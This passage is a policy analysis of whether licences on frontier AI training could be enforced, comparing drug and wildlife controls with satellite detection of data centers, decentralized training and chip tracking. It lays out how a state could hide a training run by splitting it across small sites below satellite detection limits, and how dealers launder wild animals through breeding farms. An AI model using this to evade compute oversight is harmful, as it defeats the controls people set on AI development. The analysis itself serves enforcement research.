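A chemist can also change a molecule slightly so that it is no longer on the list of controlled substances. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* counts 755 new psychoactive substances on the market in 2024, including 118 that had never appeared before. Until governments add a new drug to the list, selling it may not break any licensing rule. Some governments have responded by broadening their definitions. At the March meeting, Britain described its ban on the whole nitazene family, and Singapore said that it now defines new drugs by their effect instead of their chemical structure.

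The Afghan ban may have helped the synthetic opioid industry, which is less visible. UNODC thinks the growing supply of synthetic opioids since 2022 could mean a permanent shift away from plant-based ones, according to Drink and Drugs News' *Global opioid market at a ‘turning point’, says UNODC*. The ban is unlikely to be the only cause, because fentanyl had spread through North America years earlier. But it shows that judging a rule by the activity satellites can see is risky, because the visible crop may shrink while buyers switch to drugs that no satellite can find.

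### Wildlife permits at the border

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) has regulated trade in wild animals and plants since 1975. It covers more than 40,000 species. It bans almost all commercial trade in wild specimens of the most endangered species, which are listed in Appendix I. Most of the others are listed in Appendix II and can be traded legally with an export permit. Before issuing a permit, the exporting country must find that the trade will not harm the survival of the species and that the seller obtained the specimen legally. Appendix I specimens also need an import permit.

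At the border, an officer checks the permit's signature, security stamp and expiry date, then confirms that the species, number and any tags or microchips match the cargo. The officer also looks at a one-letter source code, such as W for wild or C for bred in captivity. Used permits are cancelled so that a trader cannot present them again.

<br>

This check is weaker than the one for morphine. Most CITES trade has no equivalent of the annual estimate that limits what a country may import, and an Appendix II shipment can legally go ahead without an import permit. The goods are also harder to identify. The young of the protected European eel look almost the same as those of other eels, and few customs officers can recognize a species of rosewood from a sawn plank. Officers open only a small share of the containers that pass through a large port, so a smuggler may do better to misdeclare the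 cargo than to forge a permit. CITES also doesn't apply when a poacher sells to a buyer in the same country.

### Wild animals sold as captive-bred

Dealers can use breeding farms to evade the rules, because permits for captive-bred animals are usually easier to get. A dealer buys wild-caught animals, moves them through a farm and declares that they were bred there. The government then issues a genuine permit that matches the cargo in species and number but wrongly lists the animals as captive-bred.

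Mislabelled animals can make up most of a trade. Two biologists who traced green pythons through Indonesian dealers and farms between 2009 and 2011 estimated that at least 80% of those exported as captive-bred had come from the wild.

An inspector can catch a careless dealer by comparing a farm's exports with the number of animals it could have bred. Suppose a farm has 50 breeding females, each lays 15 eggs a year, and 60% of the young survive long enough to sell. The farm can produce 50 × 15 × 0.6 = 450 animals a year. If it exports 2,000 in a year, at least 1,550 came from somewhere else. A more careful dealer keeps enough breeding animals to make the export numbers plausible, so the inspector needs evidence from the animals themselves.

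Several laboratory tests can supply it:

- **DNA** identifies the species, even from powder or a piece of wood. It can also test a claim of parentage, since an animal inherits one copy of each genetic marker from each parent. If a python's markers repeatedly fail to match those of its supposed parents, the claim is false.
- **Stable isotopes**, which are slightly heavier or lighter forms of the same element, reflect diet. Farmed animals often eat different food from wild ones, and their scales or feathers may show it.
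- **Radiocarbon** gives the age of ivory, because nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s sharply raised the amount of carbon-14 in the air. Researchers who dated ivory from large seizures made between 2002 and 2014 found that about 90% came from elephants that had died less than three years before. Traffickers were therefore selling mostly newly poached ivory, not old stock.

These tests can also guide the police. DNA from large ivory seizures matched elephant populations in a few areas of Africa, so investigators learned where the poachers were working. But a laboratory needs a sample, reference data and usually several days or weeks. Forensic tests help officials classify goods they have already stopped, but don't help them find goods in containers that nobody opens.

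### Why seizures do not measure detection

The latest UN figures on illegal wildlife trade cover 2015 to 2021. UN News (2024) reports that authorities across 162 countries and territories seized about 4,000 species of animals and plants, roughly 3,250 of them on the CITES lists. Nordot reports that the seizures included about 13 million individual animals and plants, and the World Economic Forum (2024) gives a total of around 16,000 tonnes. The data come from governments' own records, so a country that searches carefully and reports everything can look worse than one that does neither.

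Drug seizures have grown much faster. Authorities in East and South-East Asia seized 349 tons of methamphetamine in 2025, 48% more than the year before and over five times as much as a decade earlier, according to UNODC (2026). Ketamine seizures nearly tripled to 52.5 tons. UNODC takes this as evidence of a growing market, but the figures alone could also mean that the police had become better at finding drugs. The amount seized is a product of two unknowns:

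amount seized = amount trafficked × share intercepted

In the example below, seizures double from 100 to 200 tons for opposite reasons.

| | Trafficked | Seized | Share intercepted | Reaches buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 tons | 100 tons | 10% | 900 tons |
| Second year, if trafficking grows | 2,500 tons | 200 tons | 8% | 2,300 tons |
| Second year, if policing improves | 1,000 tons | 200 tons | 20% | 800 tons |

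Police could report record seizures in the second year of either case, even though in one of them the intercepted share has fallen and more than twice as much reaches buyers.

To tell the two apart, analysts need information that does not come from seizures. Prices help, because a drug that becomes cheaper while demand holds steady is probably more plentiful. Satellites give a separate estimate of opium production, but no comparable estimate exists for methamphetamine or most wildlife. An agency could also test itself by sending harmless packages through its own border posts. If officers found 12 out of 200, the interception rate would be about 6%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The result would apply only to the concealment methods the testers had thought of.

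An AI licence would have the same problem. If inspectors found four unlicensed data centers in one year and eight in the next, the figures would not show whether the rule was failing or the inspectors were getting better at finding them.

### When partial control is enough

Licensing can thus control a lawful trade well while a large unlicensed trade persists. How useful this partial control is depends on how the harm accumulates. Each dose of heroin does separate damage, so stopping a third of the supply helps even if the rest gets through. Licensing the lawful trade is also useful in itself, because hospitals can buy morphine without much of it leaking to traffickers.

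Wildlife controls can sometimes achieve their whole purpose while stopping only some of the poaching. Suppose a population of 10,000 elephants would grow by 5%, or 500 animals, in a year without poaching. If poachers kill 800, the population shrinks by 300. If enforcement halves the killing to 400, it grows by 100, even though poachers still get away with hundreds of crimes.

The calculation changes when one success is enough to cause the harm. Someone trying to build a nuclear bomb may need only one shipment of highly enriched uranium. If n people each make one attempt and the overseer stops each with an independent probability d, the chance that at least one gets through is

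1 − dⁿ

If each of ten smuggling attempts has a 90% chance of being stopped, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. Even at 99% per attempt, that chance is almost 10%. A drug agency that intercepted 90% of shipments would be the most successful in history, but the same interception rate would probably let through enough uranium for a bomb.

An AI licence meant to make most developers test their models and follow safety rules can do much good even if smuggled AI chips supply a few who don't. If the licence is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues intend, one missed training run could defeat it. Few organizations can afford a frontier run, so inspectors would have fewer attempts to catch than they do with drugs. If they miss each attempt with a 10% chance, the chance of missing at least one is 65% over ten attempts but 19% over two. But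 a missed shipment of heroin runs out, while the developer of an unlicensed model can copy it at almost no cost and pass it to people who could never have trained it.

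## The view that frontier training is already visible

A frontier training run needs as much electricity as a town or a city, so analysts who think that training is already visible regard it as heavy industry. They think it is harder to hide than smuggled drugs, because a valuable shipment of drugs may be very small.

A good example is Stargate Abilene, a data center in Texas where OpenAI uses Oracle's chips. The site covers 3.5 square kilometres, costs about $32 billion, and had around 3,000 workers in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has produced much of the public evidence about large data centers.

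Construction also gives early warning. At the rate assumed earlier, the finished site could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. But contractors began clearing the land in May 2024, and the first of the eight buildings became fully operational in September 2025, so an overseer watching for construction would have had about 16 months to ask what the site was for. The warning is shorter when a company converts an existing building. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, reportedly built the first cluster of its Colossus data center in an old Memphis factory in 122 days.

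### From chips to megawatts

An H100 draws 700 watts. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, add about 575 watts per chip for the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors and network cards, and roughly 10% for storage and networking equipment elsewhere in the building:

(700 + 575) × 1.1 ≈ 1,400 watts per chip

That makes 140 megawatts (MW) for 100,000 chips, and they put the total at about 150 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 130 MW, based on Nvidia's specification for the servers. These figures are for "IT power", the power the computing equipment needs. Cooling and other losses add 20 to 40%, so the whole site needs roughly 160 to 210 MW.

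When Patel and Nishball wrote in June 2024, no single data center building could supply that much to a new cluster. The largest sites are now several times bigger. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, published in late November 2026, and its figures for a Huawei site in Horinger, in northern China.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power per 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 84 MW |
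| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 127 MW |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 81 MW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 | 88 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 83 MW |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 210 MW |

For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database could together draw 20.4 GW including cooling, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

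The last column of the table shows that a site's visibility depends on its chips. Huawei's chips need about two and a half times as much power as those at Abilene for the same computation, so a developer that cannot buy the best chips has to build a more conspicuous site. But performance per watt has been rising about 1.6-fold a year, which halves the power needed for a run of fixed size roughly every 18 months and makes the run less conspicuous. So far, companies have responded by building larger sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

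### What shows from outside

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which has to leave the building. An Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to equipment outdoors. From above, air-cooled chillers look like rows of boxes with many small fans, while cooling towers have fewer and much larger fans.

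The power supply is also visible. Most sites have a substation, where the grid connection enters, and long rows of diesel generators in case the grid fails. Some companies add gas turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection. At Abilene, the turbines had an initial capacity of 360 MW, according to permit documents examined by Cleanview, a company that tracks power projects. A warehouse may be as large as a data hall, but it has loading bays along its sides instead of cooling units and generators.

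Infrared cameras can record the heat itself, and Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising for finding concealed sites. The satellite company SatVu says it can take thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 metres by day and night, according to DataCentreNews UK. At that resolution, an analyst could see which part of a large roof is warm but not count the fans.

Builders also disclose details of their sites in documents. In the United States, they normally need an air quality permit for the diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the power of each. The application for Abilene's first two buildings includes blueprints. Companies tell investors about their sites too. SpaceX's prospectus for its stock market listing gives the number of chips and the megawatts for successive stages of Colossus 2.

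### How Epoch AI gets from fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers combine these signatures:

1. They find a site through company announcements, news reports, databases or social media, then locate it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognized buildings of a type they had seen at an Amazon site in Indiana.
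2. They buy images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less, identify the type of cooling equipment, and count the units and fans.
3. They estimate the cooling capacity of each unit from the number and size of its fans, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate: IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for heat from other equipment.
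4. They work out which chips the owner probably installed, from its known purchases at the time, and calculate: number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × an allowance for the rest of the equipment).
5. They compare the result with permits, company statements and any other evidence.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on step 3. For its seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, the model gives an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow through the towers listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

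Few checks are that close. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118% of it. They had adjusted the model using those same cases, so its errors on new sites may be larger. Epoch AI estimates that, in general, the true IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of its figure about 80% of the time.

For Abilene, the researchers had six estimates of the total power per building, some from company reports and others from cooling equipment or chips. These ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and they settled on 147 MW, of which about 103 MW is IT power. Each Nvidia chip there draws about 1.2 kilowatts, and other equipment raises that by a factor of 1.74. So one building holds about

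103 MW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 49,000 chips

Each of these chips does the work of 2.5 H100s, so eight buildings come to about a million H100-equivalents.

In September 2026 Oracle said that six of the buildings, with 618 MW, were ready, which is exactly 103 MW each. But Crusoe, the company developing the site, had already reported 103 MW per building, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, so the match shows that the two companies agree but doesn't confirm that the satellite method works. Colossus 2 is a better test of the method. A September 2025 image shows 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, and SpaceX's prospectus gives about 210 MW for the first cluster, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

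A 1.4-fold error would put Abilene's IT power anywhere from about 590 to 1,150 MW. That uncertainty hardly matters for licensing, because even at 590 MW the site could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days.

Misidentifying a building or its equipment can cause more serious errors. Epoch AI's researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. In two other cases, people with inside knowledge corrected what the images had suggested. In April 2026, the researchers cut their estimate of Prometheus's final capacity from 1.2 to 1.0 million H100-equivalents after an industry expert told them that one structure was not for AI and that they had misidentified several others (Epoch AI, *Changelog*). They also moved their estimated opening date for Abilene's next buildings from the start of April to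 late May because a post by Oracle implied that only two buildings were running.

### Announcements against images

Satellite images can reveal when companies exaggerate or leave things out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company statements with images of two sites.

Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had begun building a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and an image from the day before shows disturbed ground inside a marked perimeter. On 21 April 2025 the company said that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The study acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first promised that the site would be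 operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later expected to finish the initial phase in December 2026.

Announced data center schedules are often optimistic. A satellite analysis reported by the Financial Times found likely delays at about 40% of the US data center projects due in 2026, although the companies denied them (Tom's Hardware, *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*). An overseer who relied on announcements would expect computing power to arrive earlier than it does.

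The other site in the study, the original Colossus in Memphis, is closer to a licensing case. The federation reports that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. By April 2025, campaigners had photographed 35 turbines there from an aircraft. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

A similar dispute followed in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed turbines for its newer data centers. When campaigners sued in April 2026, they believed there were 33 turbines. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. xAI may have added some between the counts. Even so, outsiders could check the equipment without entering the site, and in Memphis their evidence led to a change.

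The federation considers satellite images good for following construction at a known address but poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because many of the buildings look too ordinary to identify.

### Horinger: a Chinese site seen from abroad

American sites are easy to study because local governments publish permits and companies talk to investors. China is a harder test, and also the country that many proposals for an AI licence would most need to include. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a large Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI.

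The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The north zone has few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that its buildings probably do not hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have dense rows of cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans have coloured fringes, which appear when the blades are moving because the satellite camera records different colours a fraction of a second apart. These signs indicate that three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026.

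No image shows which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales, assuming that Huawei installs chips about four months after selling them. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equal to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range from 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, then the world's largest AI data center by computing capacity. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2, which reduces Horinger's share to between 5 and 6%.

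Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data center regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If they are right, a small team with commercial images can identify a rival country's leading AI sites and tell which buildings are running, without that country's permission.

The chip estimate is less certain because it depends on Huawei using its own chips. If the operating buildings held Nvidia chips like those at Abilene, the same 170 MW would support about 210,000 H100-equivalents, well above the top of the range. Huawei has little reason to fill its flagship site with a competitor's chips, but a government that smuggled in chips for a secret project would cause this error. An estimate from satellite images alone would then capture the site's power but understate its computing capacity by more than half.

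### Nobody was hiding these sites

Horinger began with an official ceremony, and the local government announced when one of its buildings was finished. OpenAI and its partners publicized Abilene. Epoch AI's record therefore shows how well analysts can measure sites whose owners allow them to be seen, but not how many sites they would find if owners tried to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that estimates of what satellites can detect usually assume no deliberate concealment. They consider hiding a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult but do not rule it out.

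Epoch AI's coverage cannot settle the question either. Its database covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity when it opened in November 2025, and about 46% by 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence range of 30 to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI has not looked for much of it. Its researchers concentrate on sites that opened in 2024 or later and, in the United States, on those planned to reach about 100 MW. A fairer test would give analysts a region and a fixed time to search it without access to announcements, then compare what they found with a complete list that only the testers had.

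Some sites lack the main signature even though nobody is hiding them. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space. Until then, an analyst who looks only for chillers would miss some large clusters.

Companies hide who is behind a project. Hunterbrook's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* describes how large technology firms use front companies when they apply to build, partly to avoid alerting competitors. Five elected officials in different US counties said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from telling residents about planned data centers, according to *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025). These arrangements hide a company's name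 for some months, but not the building. Hunterbrook's reporters used public records and other open sources to identify Meta.

### The same building with a new user

Finding and measuring a data center does not show who is using it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The cooling units and turbines would have looked the same before and after the deal. Both companies made the deal public, but firms often keep such arrangements secret. If they did, an overseer who assumed that the owner was also the developer would suspect the wrong company of an unlicensed run.

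A site's capacity is also a poor guide to its activity. Epoch AI's figures show how much power a site can draw, and average use is typically 60 to 80% of that. A site may run many jobs at once for different customers, so one with a million H100-equivalents is not necessarily using them all for a single run. Observers can tell from moving fans that chips are working, but not what they are working on.

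Those who consider training visible can reply that satellite images only need to produce a short list of sites large enough for a frontier run, because inspectors can then ask each owner what its chips are doing. A list of 99 addresses is much easier to check than the millions of containers that pass through a large port. This is a good argument as long as owners are required to answer.

### How many people would have to keep quiet

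Epoch AI argues that too many people would know about a large site for a government to build it in secret. A gigawatt-scale data center involves thousands of construction workers from several organizations, and nobody can vet them all thoroughly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that suppliers' records could also reveal an undeclared site, because data centers contain many specialized components besides chips.

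The formula for repeated smuggling attempts also applies to leaks. If each of 3,000 workers has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of revealing the project, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If each worker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak falls to 26%. The result depends heavily on the chance per worker, which nobody knows, and the workers' decisions would not really be independent. A government can make all of them more cautious at once by punishing leaks severely. It can also tell most of them very little, since someone who pours concrete does not need to know which chips the building will hold.

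The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a large secret that held. More than 100,000 people worked on it, most without knowing its purpose, and the American public learned of it only when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima. But Soviet intelligence had sources inside the project years earlier, which may matter more for an AI agreement because the rival government is the one that needs to know. Epoch AI considers the comparison misleading because rival governments and even private researchers can now search for a site of this size from space.

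The argument is much weaker when the building is no secret. A company could train without a licence in a data center it has already publicly declared. Thousands of builders and suppliers would then have nothing to reveal, and only the people who knew what the chips were running would need to keep quiet.

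## The view that training can be hidden, and how small a site can be found

Abilene is easy to find because its owners put a million H100-equivalents in one place, where the chips work together most efficiently. A government that wants to train in secret can accept some inefficiency and divide the work among much smaller buildings. Unlike a company, it also controls its airspace and can tell electricity suppliers what to disclose, so a rival has to rely mainly on national technical means, the satellites and other intelligence tools that a state can use without the other side's cooperation.

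### Twenty small sites instead of one large one

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI advise overseers to focus on tracking AI chips rather than looking for secret data centers. They imagine a training run that needs 100,000 H100s, which would draw about 130 MW at a single site. If the run were split among 20 sites, each would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. With newer chips like those at Abilene, each site would need about 4 MW for the same computing capacity.

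Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each of these sites. It might not have to build them, since hundreds of existing data centers have enough power. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford it.

Scher and Thiergart also expect much of the effort spent searching for data centers to be wasted. When they wrote, more than 80% of the power used by data centers went to work other than AI, so inspectors who visited every medium-sized site would mostly find ordinary servers. Some sites would run classified government networks, and states would be least willing to admit foreign inspectors to those. Scher and Thiergart still want overseers to watch data center construction, but they trust this less than counting chips.

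### How distant sites train one model

The example assumes that 20 separate sites can work on one model. In conventional training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works through different data. After every step, the groups exchange their proposed adjustments, which means sending a number for each parameter. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long one exchange would take for a model with 671 billion parameters over a typical home connection:

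2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

Training such a model takes about 235,000 exchanges, or 5,000 years.

In 2023, researchers published a method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) that avoids most of these exchanges. Each site trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then work out how far each copy has moved from the common starting point, and average the results:

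average change = (change at site 1 + ... + change at site M) ÷ M

They use this average to update the shared model and start the next round from it. With 500 steps per round, they communicate 500 times less often, which cuts the 5,000 years to ten and lowers quality only a little. Developers can save much more time by compressing what they send. A government could also give its sites much faster connections than a household has.

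The method wastes some computation because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the waste grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training computation, so the developer needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If each further eightfold increase multiplies the requirement by 1.5 again, 20 sites need about 1.8 times as much computation as one. Spread across 20 sites, 100,000 H100s would then take about 52 days to match a 10²⁶ FLOP run that takes 29 days at one site.

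That is a much larger penalty than Scher and Thiergart's 30%, although it is extrapolated from experiments far below frontier scale. Three extra weeks would matter to a company in a close race, but less to a government whose competitors had agreed not to train at all.

### The largest runs so far

Companies already train across several large sites. Google used multiple data centers for its first Gemini models. Public estimates cited by Scher and Thiergart suggest 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, equivalent to roughly 14,000 to 22,000 H100s in total. More recently, Microsoft has connected data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they can train models together, as it announced in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. They are about 700 miles apart and each holds hundreds of thousands of chips, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*

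These sites have fast private links and are far too large to hide. But they show that companies have lawful reasons to improve decentralized training, such as a shortage of power in any one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites, though Epoch expects developers to expand single sites first.

Runs over ordinary internet connections have been much smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). The participants alternated between computing for 20 minutes and exchanging heavily compressed updates for 70 seconds, so their chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. On standard tests, the model performed about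 as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

A common rule of thumb puts the computation in a run at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The participants reached this amount of compute with equipment equivalent to roughly 400 H100s. It is almost half the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training, and about 1/200 of 10²⁶ FLOP.

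TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports a run that trained a larger model, with 100 billion parameters, at about 65% of the speed of centralized training. But the run used only 48 older chips in five American data centers. These chips are equivalent to about 15 H100s and would need more than two years to match the computation in the Covenant run, so the run was probably smaller than one would expect from the number of parameters.

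Google DeepMind has tested a version of DiLoCo in which sites do not have to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using connections that data centers can obtain without building a new network. In experiments, Gemma 4 models trained this way averaged 64.1% on standard tests, compared with 64.4% for those trained conventionally.

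The method also tolerates hardware failures well. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) includes a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. Chips that had to stay synchronized did useful work 58% of the time, even when the system could keep running without the broken ones. Dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised this to 93%.

Efficiency figures that count only the time lost to communication can make split training look better than it is. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), researchers trained a small model on three supercomputers and measured a communication overhead of only 6%. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in one place.

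Nobody has publicly trained a current frontier model across 20 modest sites. In December 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest conventional ones, according to Epoch AI. Their computation had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips, but this obstacle does not apply to a state that already owns 100,000 chips.

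### How small a site satellites can find

Each of Scher and Thiergart's 20 sites would be smaller than anything satellites are known to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on Joshua Clymer's 2025 experiment with a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

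The four missed sites drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW, so the experiment did not test a site of 6 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The limit is still plausible because cooling equipment becomes more ordinary as a site shrinks.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Other buildings that have it | Data centers above this power worldwide |
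|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mainly very large buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | No direct estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre shipping container and need no unusual equipment outside.

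The counts in the last column are 70% confidence intervals from a 2023 study. They are probably too low, because the study missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for their own use. Even so, the table shows how quickly the search grows as sites get smaller. An overseer could examine a thousand large data centers one by one, but smaller sites are hidden among tens of thousands of data centers and millions of other buildings. If a program searched a million buildings with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them.

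A steady demand of 10 MW stands out to a utility, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock, so electricity records alone may not show that a site is training AI. A site drawing 0.1 MW is hard to tell apart from millions of ordinary businesses. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can refuse them entry. Vibration and noise sensors have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are impractical for searching a whole country.

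Whether a 10 MW detection limit is good enough depends on the compute threshold. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s in one place to finish within 90 days at the rate assumed earlier. Satellites should find a site that size if nobody has disguised it. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3,200 H100s, and one of 10²⁴ needs about 320. The MIRI draft's ban therefore covers runs that would fit in a single building drawing well under 10 MW.

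### Chips without an address

An overseer can also use sales records to trace where chips went. According to Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them (78%) to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

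Locating the chips is harder. Epoch AI's database of sites still covers only about half of the world's AI computing capacity, and an overseer can know that a company owns a million chips without knowing which buildings they are in. Most of the unlocated chips are presumably in ordinary commercial use.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, since a violator cannot use more chips than are missing. The real maximum is probably much lower, because no single owner is likely to have all the missing chips.

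But a million is a loose limit. A secret run with 100,000 chips would need only a tenth of the missing ones, or 0.5% of the world total. Even if 99% of all chips were traced, the rest could be enough for two such runs. A government might also use chips recorded under the name of a domestic company, in which case the count would balance even though the chips were in the wrong place.

### Why the search is likely to fail first

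Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks and ask what happens to each as the size of a dangerous run falls:

- **Preventing escape:** chips in monitored sites must not do prohibited work.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition:** newly made chips must go to monitored sites.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** the overseer must find existing chips that nobody has declared.

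They define an "enforcement breaking point" as the threshold at which a measure stops working. In their view, preventing escape has no clear breaking point. Inspectors know where the chips are and can watch them one by one. If monitoring leaves doubts, someone can switch off the power. The cost rises with the number of sites, but a small site is not inherently harder to inspect than a large one.

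New chips are also fairly easy to control because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Governments could track chips from these factories or, in the extreme case, halt production. A secret factory might become possible if much simpler chips were enough for dangerous work, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied.

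The search for hidden sites has no such fallback. As sites shrink, they lose their distinctive equipment, more buildings resemble them and fewer people know about them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search to become unworkable while the other two tasks are still manageable. They also expect the size of site that matters to fall as algorithms and hardware improve. In the eight proposals for international agreements they compared, preventing escape received more attention than acquisition or hidden sites.

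If an agreement controlled all new chips, the search would be limited to chips that existed when the agreement began. A government could still leave some of these out of its first declaration, and they would remain usable for years.

Koopmanschap and Barten's ranking covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles. If a government refuses to admit inspectors, preventing escape may fail before anyone has looked for a hidden site. The ranking is convincing for a state that admits inspectors to its declared sites and cheats elsewhere.

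### What splitting does to the odds

Splitting a run makes each site harder to find but gives the overseer more sites to find. If there are n sites and the overseer finds each with an independent probability p, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an overseer has an independent 10% chance of finding each of 20 sites, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one. With a 2% chance for each site, that falls to 33%. If the overseer would have a 90% chance of finding a single large site, splitting it into 20 small ones helps the violator only if the chance of finding each is below about 11%.

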